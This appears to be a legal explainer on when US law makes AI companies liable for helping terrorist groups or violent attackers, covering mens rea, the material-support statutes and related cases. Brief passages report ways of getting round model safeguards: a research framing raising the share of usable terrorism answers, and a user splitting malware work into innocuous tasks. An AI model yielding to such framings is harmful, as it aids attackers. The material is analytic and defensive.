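# What AI providers must know to be liable when their models help violent actors

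## What kinds of mental state can make a company liable, and what must it know about?

Most crimes, and many of the wrongs for which people sue each other, depend on both what a person did and the person's mental state at the time. Lawyers call this mental state mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Because of this requirement, a getaway driver can be guilty of a bank robbery, while a taxi driver who unknowingly picks up the robber is not.

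Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions and carry out tasks on almost any subject, and a few of these users are violent. When a terrorist group or a lone attacker gets help from a model, the company that offers it has normally done for that user what it does for everyone. Its liability then depends largely on what it intended, knew or disregarded. US law has several standards for that, and which one applies depends on who brings the case, under which statute, and over what kind of violence.

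### From purpose to strict liability

The usual reference point in the United States is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 1962. The Code is not itself law, but many states copied its definitions. A hardware shop that sells a crowbar can illustrate them.

Purpose is the highest level. The shopkeeper acts with purpose if the burglary is her "conscious object". For example, she might have a grudge against a neighbour and sell the crowbar so that the customer will break in next door. If she would be just as content for the customer to go home and do nothing, she lacks purpose, even if she is sure the burglary will happen.

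The next mental state is actual knowledge. For example, the customer says the crowbar is for breaking in through the neighbour's back door tonight, and the shopkeeper believes this and makes the sale. Under the Code, a person knows a circumstance if they are aware of it, and knows a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow.

Suppose instead that she is nearly sure what the crowbar is for, and cuts the customer off with "don't tell me". This is willful blindness. The Code does not use the phrase, but it treats a person who is aware of a "high probability" that a fact exists as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. Federal courts also require that the person took deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

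Recklessness requires less certainty. If the customer asks which tool opens a patio door quietly, and the shopkeeper suspects a break-in but sells the crowbar anyway, she has consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Code also requires that ignoring the risk be a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do, so brushing aside a faint worry would not count.

If the customer asks the same question while she is watching football and she notices nothing, she is at most negligent, meaning that she should have been aware of the risk but was not. Civil courts, which hear most negligence cases, ask only whether she took reasonable care, while the Code requires a gross failure.

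Strict liability does not depend on the seller's state of mind. If a crowbar snaps because of a flaw in the steel that no inspection would have revealed, the injured customer can still recover damages from the shop in most US states. Strict liability is rare in criminal law. According to Doyle (2023), in *Terrorist Material Support*, a Congressional Research Service study, legislatures have used it mostly for regulatory offenses punished by fines or short jail terms.

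Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of purpose is enough where a statute requires knowledge. Where a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Federal courts instead usually presume that a defendant must know the facts that make the conduct illegal, and Doyle explains that a severe penalty strengthens this presumption.

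### Knowledge of what?

We need to specify which facts the shopkeeper knew, because she may be certain of one and ignorant of another. The same is true of a company that runs a model.

| Object of the knowledge | Hardware shop | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The customers in general | Some crowbars sold this year will open other people's doors | Some users are violent |
| Who this customer is | This customer belongs to a gang of burglars | This account belongs to a designated group |
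| What this customer plans | This customer means to break into a house | This user plans an attack |
| What this sale does | This crowbar will open that door | This answer helps the attack |

The rows are independent. A shopkeeper who recognises a gang member and sells him paint for his daughter's bedroom knows the second fact, but the sale has nothing to do with burglary. If she sells a crowbar to a stranger who has just told her his burglary plan, she knows the third and fourth facts but not the second.

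Whether a company has the required knowledge depends heavily on whether it must know about its users as a whole or about a particular user. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in five million plans an attack in a given year. A company with 500 million users should expect about a hundred such users, and if users are independent of each other, the chance that it has none is about e^−100, which is effectively zero. The company is therefore practically certain that it serves would-be attackers. But it should put the chance that a randomly chosen user is one of them at one in five million, which is far short of knowledge and probably too small to count as a substantial risk.

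If the law required only knowledge that some users were violent, every AI provider would meet the standard, as would every phone company and car rental firm, and the result would be close to strict liability. If it required knowledge that a particular answer would help a particular attack, hardly any company would be liable unless an employee read the conversation in time. Changing what a company must know about can therefore affect the outcome more than lowering the required mental state from knowledge to recklessness.

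Civil cases about aiding terrorists use an intermediate mental state called general awareness, which means knowing that one plays some part in a wider unlawful activity without knowing of the particular act. The shopkeeper has it if she realises that she has become the gang's regular supplier, even if she knows nothing about the house the gang is targeting tonight.

Courts disagree about what a defendant must be aware of, and convictions depend on the answer. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, recounts the California case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building after some thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge, reasoning that she must have known of a high probability that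 someone would die. The Court of Appeal thought it enough that she consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that she had to be aware of engaging in "conduct that endangers the life of another". All three courts had the same evidence about her state of mind, but they differed on how likely the harm had to seem to her and whether that harm had to be death or only serious injury.

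### Crimes and lawsuits, one's own wrong and someone else's

The same act can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. In a criminal case, the government seeks prison or a fine and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the injured person or the family sues for money and generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that an employee understood what a user was planning, a civil jury should find that the employee knew, but a criminal jury should acquit. The lawsuits over shootings now pending against OpenAI are civil, so the lower burden applies. US terrorism law allows both kinds of case. Doyle notes that the criminal statutes on supporting terrorism give victims no right to sue, but that a separate section lets some victims recover three times their damages.

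The *Model Penal Code* includes corporations among the "persons" it covers, and federal statutes that begin with "whoever" normally reach companies too. A corporation has no mind, so the law attributes to it the mental states of its people. In federal criminal law, a company is liable for crimes that its officers, employees or agents commit within the scope of their jobs and for the company's benefit. That rule is easy to apply when a salesperson hears a customer's plan, but much harder when only a monitoring program detected it.

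The law also distinguishes primary liability, for a company's own wrong, from secondary liability, or aiding and abetting, for helping with someone else's. The two usually require different mental states. In a civil suit over its own wrong, such as a carelessly designed product, a company may have to pay for negligence alone. Criminal cases over a company's own wrong are harder. According to Just Security, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the flaw and put cost first. The jury acquitted. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company that operated the car and charged the backup driver instead.

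To be guilty of aiding a crime, a helper must normally want the crime to succeed, not just know about it. Two cases show how prosecutors try to prove this against companies or their officers. In 2018 the US Department of Justice seized Backpage.com, a classified-ads site, and charged seven people who had created or managed it with facilitating prostitution, among other things. The indictment described staff who removed explicit wording from ads before publishing them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a court convicted three more after trial. The department had also indicted FedEx in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. It alleged that regulators and Congress had warned the company repeatedly and that FedEx kept shipping even after pharmacy owners were arrested. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the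 trial without giving a reason.

(Neither was strictly an aiding case. The Backpage officers faced a statute with its own requirement of intent, and FedEx faced charges of distribution and conspiracy. The question of intent was much the same.)

Just Security distinguishes FedEx from Backpage by how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them. By those measures, a provider that gives every user the same general-purpose model resembles FedEx. It would resemble Backpage if its staff helped known extremists rephrase requests so that the model would answer.

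A legislature can avoid this requirement by making the help itself a crime, as the federal statutes on material support for terrorism do. Under those statutes, anyone who provides support while knowing the specified facts commits a primary offense, even if they don't want an attack to succeed.

### Developers, operators and integrators

What a company can know depends on whether it develops, operates or integrates the model. A developer trains the model, an operator runs it for users, and an integrator builds another company's model into its own product. One company often has more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and also runs ChatGPT. A bank that uses one of those models in its customer-service chat is an integrator.

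Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case, not involving terrorism, that shows how a platform's operator can know who is using a model when the model's provider does not. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic, which makes Claude, offers no service. It passed their requests through US infrastructure, used a service that retained no data, and sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. The operator knew the customers, but Anthropic learned of them only after its safety filter blocked a request to help write a grant application for risky virus research and its staff looked further. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

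A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, loses even that limited view of its users, since anyone can then run the model on a private machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted 368,944 text-generation models available on the sharing site Hugging Face on one day in May. So an integrator may know a customer's name but nothing about the model's weaknesses, while the developer knows from its own tests that the model sometimes gives dangerous answers but has never heard of the customer. Courts ordinarily ask what each defendant knew and do not combine their knowledge.

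### Designated groups and lone attackers

In the United States, the Secretary of State can designate a group as a foreign terrorist organization (FTO) if it is foreign, engages in terrorism or keeps the capability and intent to do so, and threatens US nationals or national security. Purely domestic groups cannot be designated. The Secretary tells congressional leaders seven days before publishing the designation in the Federal Register. The group then has thirty days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

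A company can easily find out whether a group is on the list, but it is usually much harder to establish whether a user belongs to that group.

Other governments keep their own lists, which do not match. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) mentions two online networks that promote extreme violence, 764 and Maniacs Murder Cult. Canada listed both in December 2025. Britain had listed Maniacs Murder Cult earlier that year. The EU added Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in February 2026, almost seven years after the US did.

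Many attackers belong to no listed group. EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks for 2025, and lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed ones. According to Europol, most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells that had formed on their own, usually with simple means such as knives. Byman and Margolis (2026) write in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* that the threat in the United States also comes mainly from lone actors and loose networks, often with blended ideologies.

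The statute against providing services to designated groups does not cover help for a person with no connection to one. A related statute covers support for certain violent crimes, whoever commits them, but only if the provider knows or intends that the support will be used for such a crime. Otherwise, the families of a lone attacker's victims mostly have to rely on ordinary state law, such as negligence and product liability. A company's staff could therefore go to prison over harmless help to a member of a designated group, while the company could face only a damages claim over much more dangerous help to an unaffiliated gunman.

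### How designated groups use AI models

The most detailed evidence of an active group using AI concerns Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist organization that the US listed as a terrorist organization in 2013. Antonia Juelich interviewed former members, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarizes her argument that AI has grown from a propaganda tool into a capability of the organization. The former members described AI helping with weapons and tactics, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). They also described jihadist groups giving their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

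This testimony is first-hand, but it is old for this field. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, which the association calls debatable. The interviews also record what fighters did with chatbots, but they are not evidence of what any company knew about those fighters.

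There is less evidence about other listed groups, and most of it concerns propaganda. Islamic State Khorasan Province, Islamic State's Afghan branch, has used synthetic video, including fake news bulletins after the Moscow concert-hall attack of March 2024, and has reportedly run AI courses for its media arm since 2023. At least one al-Qaeda affiliate has reportedly offered workshops on AI-made images and a guide to recruiting with chatbots. CSIS, which collects these reports, also cites an Indian charge sheet from May 2026 alleging that the main accused in a Delhi bombing, a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. Militants also use language models to translate and transcribe existing material.

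Europol reports propaganda, recruitment and preliminary research for attacks, but attributes them to "terrorists and violent extremists", a category that includes many people outside any listed group. ICCT counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, but these may also involve people outside any listed group.

People disagree about how much the help matters. CSIS expects a modest gain in the competence of low-level attackers, since much of the information is already online and violence is hard to carry out. Access is fairly easy. The monitoring organization Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and DW, the German broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that 32 percent of the requests produced usable information. The figure rose to 42 percent when the researchers said that the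 request was for research. These results bear on recklessness because a company that reads them can hardly claim to be unaware of the general risk, although they contain no information about any particular user.

AI companies' own reports are the only public evidence here of what a provider knew about particular accounts. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units that had used Claude to build surveillance tools. It assessed "with high confidence" that the units were associated with paramilitary domestic security entities. That assessment leaves open whether the units belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, which is on the US list of designated groups, or to an agency that is not. A provider can therefore be fairly sure it has served a repressive state without knowing whether its users belong to a designated group, the fact on which the statute about those groups depends.

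It can be even harder to know what an answer will be used for. In a separate Iranian case, a user was building malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small web-development tasks that each looked harmless.

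## When is it a crime to provide a service to a designated terrorist group?

US law has two main crimes of supporting terrorism, both in title 18 of the federal code. Section 2339A punishes helping anyone commit a violent crime. Section 2339B makes it a crime to help a designated terrorist group, whatever the help is for.

### The elements of each crime

Under section 2339A of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support to terrorists*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant

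1. provided material support or resources, or hid their nature, location, source or ownership, and
2. knew or intended that someone would use them to prepare or carry out one of a list of violent crimes, or to get away afterwards.

The statute does not put "knowingly" before "provides", but Doyle expects courts to require knowledge anyway because the sentence can be up to 15 years, or life if someone dies. The listed crimes include arson on federal property, train wrecking, attacks with biological weapons and armed killings in federal buildings. A shooting in a school or supermarket usually breaks state murder law instead, so the statute would rarely cover help with one, even from a provider who knew the plan.

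Under section 2339B of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant

1. knowingly provided material support or resources,
2. to a foreign group that the Secretary of State had designated, and
3. knew that the group was designated, or that it engaged or had engaged in terrorism or "terrorist activity".

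The maximum sentence under 2339B is 20 years, or life if someone dies. Attempts and conspiracies are crimes under both statutes. Guilt under 2339B does not depend on how the group uses the support. If an equivalent statute covered burglary gangs, a hardware shopkeeper could go to prison for selling a listed gang paint for its clubhouse.

Both statutes define material support as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service". The listed examples range from cash and explosives to lodging, training and expert advice, and only medicine and religious materials are exempt. Training means teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. Expert advice means advice that draws on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge. There is no exception for small amounts or ordinary sales.

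Section 2339B also requires a financial institution that learns it holds a designated group's money to keep control of the money and report it to the Treasury. Knowingly failing to do so carries a penalty of at least $50,000. Other businesses have no such duty under this section, so an AI company that finds a designated group among its users has to stop serving it but does not have to report what it found under 2339B.

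### Why the Supreme Court did not require intent

The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organization, wanted to help two designated groups without helping their violence: the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which has fought for a Kurdish state in Turkey, and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. In 1998 the organization went to court with its president, five Tamil nonprofits and a Tamil physician. Among other things, they wanted to train PKK members to settle disputes through international law and show them how to petition the United Nations. They feared prosecution, and argued that a person who gives support through speech should be guilty only if they intend to further the group's illegal activities.

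The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Chief Justice Roberts relied mainly on the text of 2339B, which requires knowledge of the organization's connection to terrorism. Congress had required intent to further violence, or knowledge of it, in 2339A and in a neighbouring statute on financing attacks. It had not done so in 2339B, even when it clarified the mental state in 2004. Roberts also found no wording that required intent for speech but not for cash, and wrote that the plaintiffs were asking the Court "not to interpret §2339B, but to revise it".

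The plaintiffs also argued that peaceful help does not aid terrorism. Roberts answered that support is fungible, because if a charity pays for a group's clinic, the group can spend its own money on explosives. He cited a State Department affidavit that terrorist groups keep no "firewalls" between their charitable and violent work. He added that outside help gives a group legitimacy, which brings in recruits and money, and that it strains relations with allies such as Turkey. He thought even lessons in peaceful negotiation could be dangerous, because the PKK might negotiate to buy time and then attack again.

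But the ruling does not reach independent activity. The statute covers a service "to" a group, and the Court read "to" as requiring a connection between the service and the group. Americans may praise the PKK, lobby for it and even join it. The crime begins when they act in coordination with the group or at its direction. The plaintiffs asked how much coordination that takes, including whether any communication with any member would be enough and whether a relationship through an intermediary would count. Roberts called these questions hypothetical and left them for a case with concrete facts.

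The First Amendment normally protects teaching and advocacy. The government argued that Section 2339B regulates conduct and so needs only a modest justification. The Court disagreed because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. They could share general knowledge but not teach a specific skill. The Court therefore applied a more demanding test. The statute passed, largely because the justices gave weight to the factual judgments of Congress and the State Department about how terrorist groups work. Roberts limited the holding to the activities before the Court. He wrote that other applications to speech might fail, and that the Court was not suggesting Congress could extend the same ban to domestic organizations.

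Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, could not see how teaching someone to petition the UN frees up resources a group could spend on bombs. He thought the argument that support makes a group look legitimate had "no natural stopping place", since independent praise lends legitimacy at least as well as coordinated praise. For speech and association, he would have required proof that the defendant knew the help was significantly likely to further the group's terrorist aims, or was willfully blind to it. Roberts replied that the statute covers coordinated advocacy but not independent advocacy, and that Congress had used Breyer's standard in 2339A and left it out of 2339B.

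Roberts has the stronger argument about the text. Breyer's doubt about whether teaching is fungible is harder to answer, but it would be of limited help to an AI company. He counted computer training and computer programming as fungible, and people use AI models for a great deal of programming.

### Translators and lone bombers

Two recent appeals show what kind of connection to the group the courts look for.

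Benjamin Carpenter, of Tennessee, ran a publishing outfit that translated Islamic State propaganda. In February 2021 an FBI agent posing as an affiliate of the group asked him to help translate a video, which the agent said the group's leadership needed. Carpenter passed the work to a colleague and sent back the finished transcript. Agents arrested him while he was arranging a second. A jury convicted him of attempting to provide material support, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

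Carpenter pointed out on appeal that translation is not among the statute's examples. In *United States v. Carpenter* (2025), Chief Judge Sutton wrote for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, that the list is not complete because it starts with "including", and that translation resembles the expert advice and financial services on it. He used a phrase from *Holder* to define a service as "concerted activity", which Carpenter engaged in by taking an assignment from a man he believed spoke for the Islamic State.

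Carpenter went to prison for translation work of a kind that chatbots do every day, and militants already use language models to translate. But a company would usually lack Carpenter's belief that he was working for a terrorist group. His belief was mistaken, but that was no defense because he was charged with attempt.

Akayed Ullah had no contact with the Islamic State. In December 2017 he set off a pipe bomb in a passage beneath the Port Authority Bus Terminal in New York, injuring himself and several commuters. He told detectives he did it "on behalf of the Islamic State". He had watched the group's videos, which urged supporters to attack America. A jury convicted him on six counts, including one under 2339B.

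The Second Circuit reversed that count by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Ullah* (2026), though Ullah's life sentence on other counts stands. Prosecutors had argued that he provided himself to the group as "personnel" and that the bombing was a "service" to it. The statute excludes from "personnel" anyone who acts "entirely independently" of the group, and the majority thought a man could not sensibly be said to work under the direction of an organization that did not know he existed. It read the same limit into "service", as the Supreme Court had in *Holder*. Otherwise, it said, a journalist who already wrote in favour of a Tamil state would become a criminal by watching a Tamil Tigers video that asked for such articles and then continuing to write them.

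Judge Menashi, dissenting, thought that broadcasting instructions is how the Islamic State directs attackers, and that Ullah followed those instructions. Beck, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. v. Ullah and the Problem With the 'Lone Wolf'*, worry that investigators will lose a way to act before an attack. They contrast Ullah's case with that of Thomas Osadzinski, a Chicago student who wrote a program to copy Islamic State propaganda across the messaging service Telegram. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, upheld his conviction because he was answering a directive in one of the group's videos, although the government showed no direct contact with its members. Beck and colleagues say prosecutors could not have brought that case under *Ullah*. The statute's reach may therefore depend on where in the country a case is brought.

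If, under *Ullah*, a man who bombs a subway in the Islamic State's name is not serving the group, then an AI company whose model helped him is presumably not serving it either. Prosecutors would have to charge the company under 2339A instead and prove that it knew what he was going to do. In the Seventh Circuit, they could more easily argue that the help reached the group through him.

### A chatbot account

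Suppose someone in Boko Haram's media unit opens a free chatbot account under a false name and uses it to translate sermons, plan food deliveries and fix the group's website. Has the chatbot's provider provided a service "to" Boko Haram?

A prosecutor would say that a company provides a service to a designated group when it knowingly lets the group use a chatbot, even one open to everyone. The definition covers "any" service, and its examples include lodging and transportation, which businesses ordinarily sell to the general public. A hotel that knowingly houses the group's fighters cannot defend itself by saying that it rents rooms to everybody. In 2008 Javed Iqbal, who ran a satellite television business in New York, pleaded guilty to supporting Hezbollah by carrying its channel. The chatbot also does what the user tells it to, which fits a dictionary definition of service that the U.S.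 Supreme Court quoted in *Holder*, "an act done for the benefit or at the command of another". The protection for independent advocacy seems not to apply, because the company is dealing with the group and not merely speaking in its favor.

The company would answer that the statute covers only support "coordinated with or under the direction of" a designated group, and that it has coordinated nothing with Boko Haram. It built the model before the account existed and offers it to everyone on the same terms. It could also cite *Ullah*, where Menashi compared Ullah to a customer who accepts a mass-market offer. The Second Circuit majority replied that nobody would describe people who buy a hamburger after seeing an advertisement as working in coordination with the restaurant. The company might argue that, by the same reasoning, the restaurant is not coordinating with its customers.

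That analogy is weaker than it looks, because the judges were asking whether the customer serves the restaurant, whereas here the company is in the restaurant's position, serving the customer. The dispute about "to" depends largely on whether the company knows who the user is. If it doesn't, it has a point about coordination, because it is hard to act in concert with someone without knowing who they are. If it knows and continues the service, the prosecutor's argument is much stronger.

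(There is a further gap between a member and the group. Boko Haram gets a service when the chatbot fixes its website. It is much less clear that it gets one when the same man asks for help with his daughter's homework.)

On the widest reading of the statute, the company need only be practically certain that some of its users belong to designated groups, even if it doesn't know which ones. It knowingly provides a service and knows what Boko Haram is, and the literal text requires nothing more.

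There are good legal reasons to reject that reading. Courts usually presume that a defendant must know the facts that make the conduct criminal, and the decisive fact here is that this customer is Boko Haram. Breyer wrote that "knowingly" normally applies to each element that follows it, including that the support goes to a terrorist organization. The majority in *Holder* disagreed with him about intent, but it too described the ban as covering speech to groups "that the speaker knows to be terrorist organizations". The better view is that someone at the company must know, or be willfully blind to, the fact that a particular account belongs to the group or to a person acting for it.

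Beyond that, the company needs to know very little. An employee who recognises the account as Boko Haram's does not need to have seen the official list. Knowing that the group carries out terrorist attacks is enough. It also does not matter that the user only wanted sermons translated.

Answers that the model gave before anyone at the company knew of the user's link to the group are not crimes under 2339B, but each answer after that is a new provision of a service. A company that bans the account promptly should be safe. A security team that leaves it running for a few weeks to learn more about the network is taking a risk, even if its motives are good. The U.S. Code allows the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, to approve support in advance, but the exception lists only personnel, training and expert advice, not services in general. If the staff believe the user is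 from the Islamic State and keep the account open anyway, *Carpenter* suggests that they could be guilty of an attempt even if the user turns out to have no connection to the group.

### Sanctions law

A company can owe a civil penalty under sanctions law even if it did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party, because civil liability under the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is strict. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists the people, companies and other organizations, including terrorist groups, with whom Americans may not do business. In 2025 the maximum penalty for each violation was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. OFAC considers what the company knew when it sets the amount.

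In 2023, Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million in a settlement over software and services that had reached sanctioned people and places, partly because it sold through resellers and lacked full information about the end customers. An AI company whose model is built into other firms' products is in much the same position.

A crime under the sanctions statute requires willfulness, meaning the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Section 2339B does not require that knowledge. A manager who knows that a customer is a designated group but believes that free accounts are legal may therefore be guilty under 2339B, but not of a sanctions crime.

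| Rule | Who receives the service | What the provider must know | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A | Anyone | That the help is for a listed violent crime | 15 years; life if someone dies |
| Section 2339B | A designated foreign group | That the group is listed or engages in terrorism | 20 years; life if someone dies |
| Sanctions, civil | Anyone under sanctions | Nothing | $377,700 or twice the transaction (2025) |
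| Sanctions, criminal | Anyone under sanctions | That the conduct is unlawful | 20 years and $1 million |

The sanctions statute exempts "information or informational materials", and an AI company could argue that this covers its model's answers. However, Treasury regulations generally limit the exemption to material that already exists in full, such as a book. A chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks, so the exemption may not apply.

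### Lafarge

The leading prosecution of a company is the US case against Lafarge, a French cement maker that kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying the armed groups around it. In 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in federal court to conspiring to provide material support to the Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, then al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, and agreed to pay $778 million. It was the first company to face the charge, according to The Standard's *French court jails Lafarge ex-CEO for funding IS in Syria*.

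A Paris court convicted the cement company Lafarge of financing terrorism on April 13, 2026, finding that it had paid almost €5.6 million ($6.5 million) in 2013 and 2014. The money went to three armed groups, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), which quotes the judges' finding that the chief executive, Bruno Lafont, "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities". The judges sentenced him to six years in prison, starting immediately. In all, the court convicted eight former employees. The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* (2026) describes the trial as France's first of a company for financing terrorism.

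The French court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum under French law and about a fifth of what the company had paid the groups. The US penalty was roughly 120 times what Lafarge had paid them. The French court also ordered Lafarge and four former executives to pay a joint customs fine of €4.57 million for breaking sanctions. The French verdict is not final because the company and eight co-defendants appealed, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026) reported on April 28.

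The Lafarge case clearly illustrates how 2339B works, because the company wanted to sell cement and prosecutors did not have to prove that it wanted anyone to die. The case is a much less useful guide to when an AI company would be guilty, because Lafarge's managers chose to pay particular groups and knew who they were. An AI company would be in a similar position if its sales team signed a contract with a firm that it knew to be a front for the Islamic State, but its position would be very different if a stranger opened a free account.

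### Cartels and antifa groups

Until 2025 most designated groups were jihadist, separatist or far-left organizations, and few of their members lived where US technology companies do much business. In February 2025 the State Department designated eight criminal organizations: six Mexican cartels (including Sinaloa and Jalisco), the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, and MS-13, which operates in Central America and the United States. Gangs from Haiti, Ecuador and Colombia followed later that year.

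In 2023 Anne Milgram, then head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, told Congress that the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels together had about 45,000 members, associates and brokers. Many of them live in Mexico or the United States, where anyone can open an AI account and pay for it with a local card. US providers can keep out many Iranian users by blocking Iran, but they will not block Mexico.

The designations also change which mental state prosecutors must prove. Suppose a cartel's bookkeeper asks a chatbot to tidy up a payroll spreadsheet, and an employee of the provider knows who the bookkeeper works for. In 2024 prosecutors would normally have had to show that the employee meant to help the cartel commit crimes or had agreed to take part in them. Now they can charge the employee under 2339B without proving either.

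A company that served a cartel might argue that it lacked the required knowledge because it thought the cartel was a violent business, not a terrorist group, since the immigration law that defines "terrorist activity" excludes the use of weapons "for mere personal monetary gain". The argument is of little use to anyone who knows about the designation, and nearly any compliance officer would know that Sinaloa is designated.

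The main difficulty with antifa is working out who belongs to a group. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order calling antifa a "domestic terrorist organization", but no statute lets a president add a domestic group to the list. In November the State Department designated four European groups it linked to antifa: Antifa Ost in Germany, an Italian anarchist federation and two small Greek organizations. An American who goes to antifascist protests and uses a chatbot to write leaflets has no connection with any of them, and under *Ullah*, sympathy with their aims would not create one. Someone who translates a communiqué for one of the Greek groups, at its request, is in the same legal position as Carpenter.

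Ignorance is also more believable in these cases. An employee who reads that a user belongs to Revolutionary Class Self-Defense, one of the Greek organizations, may never have heard of it. If the conversation is about leaflets, the employee may not know that the group is on the list or that it has planted bombs, and there is no crime under 2339B without knowledge of at least one of those facts. If the user mentions the bombs, that may be enough to meet the knowledge requirement.

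## What does Twitter v. Taamneh require victims to prove?

Prosecutors can use section 2339B to imprison someone who knowingly serves a designated group, but a conviction gives the group's victims no right to damages. To get money from a company that helped the group, they have to sue under the Antiterrorism Act (ATA). The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* is the leading case on such suits. It requires victims to show that the company consciously took part in the wrong that injured them, by giving help that was both knowing and substantial. Showing that the company knew it had terrorists among its customers is not enough. The justices left it unclear how much a company must know, and whether it must also have meant to help.

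### Suing a donor as a terrorist

In October 1985 Palestinian hijackers seized the Italian cruise ship Achille Lauro and murdered Leon Klinghoffer, an American passenger. Congress responded with the Anti-Terrorism Act (ATA), as Mentzer recounts in *Reading Minds*. It passed the law in 1990 and, after a clerical mistake led to its repeal, again in 1992. US nationals injured by an act of international terrorism can sue and recover three times their damages, plus legal costs. The act must be dangerous to human life, break criminal law, appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government, and either happen mainly abroad or cross national borders. Families of children killed by an American gunman at an American school therefore normally can't sue under the ATA.

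The terrorists themselves are rarely worth suing, because they tend to be dead, out of reach or without money. Senator Charles Grassley, the bill's chief cosponsor, wanted the law to strike at "their lifeline, their funds". But the law's text did not mention people who merely help terrorists. In 1994 the Supreme Court held, in a securities case, that courts should not read liability for aiding into a statute that does not mention it.

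The Seventh Circuit found a way round this in a case about David Boim, a teenager with American and Israeli citizenship whom two gunmen shot dead at a bus stop near Jerusalem in 1996. His parents sued several US Muslim organizations and a man named Muhammad Salah, accusing them of funding Hamas. Posner (2008), in *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development*, wrote the opinion for the full court. He agreed that the ATA did not cover aiders, but reasoned that a donor could be liable for a wrong of his own:

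1. International terrorism includes non-violent acts, if they are dangerous to human life and violate US criminal law.
2. Giving money to Hamas is dangerous to human life, "like giving a loaded gun to a child".
3. It also violates section 2339A, if the donor has the necessary mental state, because Hamas uses its resources to kill people in Israel, and many Americans live there.
4. The donation is therefore itself an act of international terrorism.

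Triple damages are partly a punishment, so Posner required intentional misconduct. But he defined this broadly enough to include a donor who knows, but does not care, that there is a "substantial probability" that the organization engages in terrorism. The donor need not know about the bus stop attack or want anyone to die. Recklessness about what kind of organization is getting the money is enough for liability, but negligence is not.

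Giving the money for Hamas's clinics and schools was no defense, because money is fungible, as the Supreme Court later reasoned in *Holder*. Posner thought that requiring violent intent would excuse every donor except one "foolish enough to admit his true intent".

Posner also relaxed the requirement to prove causation. Suppose a hundred people each knowingly give $1,000 to a terrorist group that spends a total of $300,000, and one of its attacks kills an American. Under his reasoning, each donor is liable for the death, even though nobody can trace the money to the attack. Judge Diane Wood, who dissented in part, objected that this put no limit on how remote a donor could be. Posner would not rule out liability even for a gift in 1995 and a killing in 2045. He exempted Doctors Without Borders, because a doctor who treats a wounded fighter is helping the patient, not the group.

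The Seventh Circuit reversed the judgment against Salah, who had been in Israeli custody when section 2339A took effect, and vacated the one against the Holy Land Foundation. The other organizations lost, and the award came to $156 million after trebling, according to JURIST's *Seventh Circuit upholds $156M verdict against Muslim charities* (2008).

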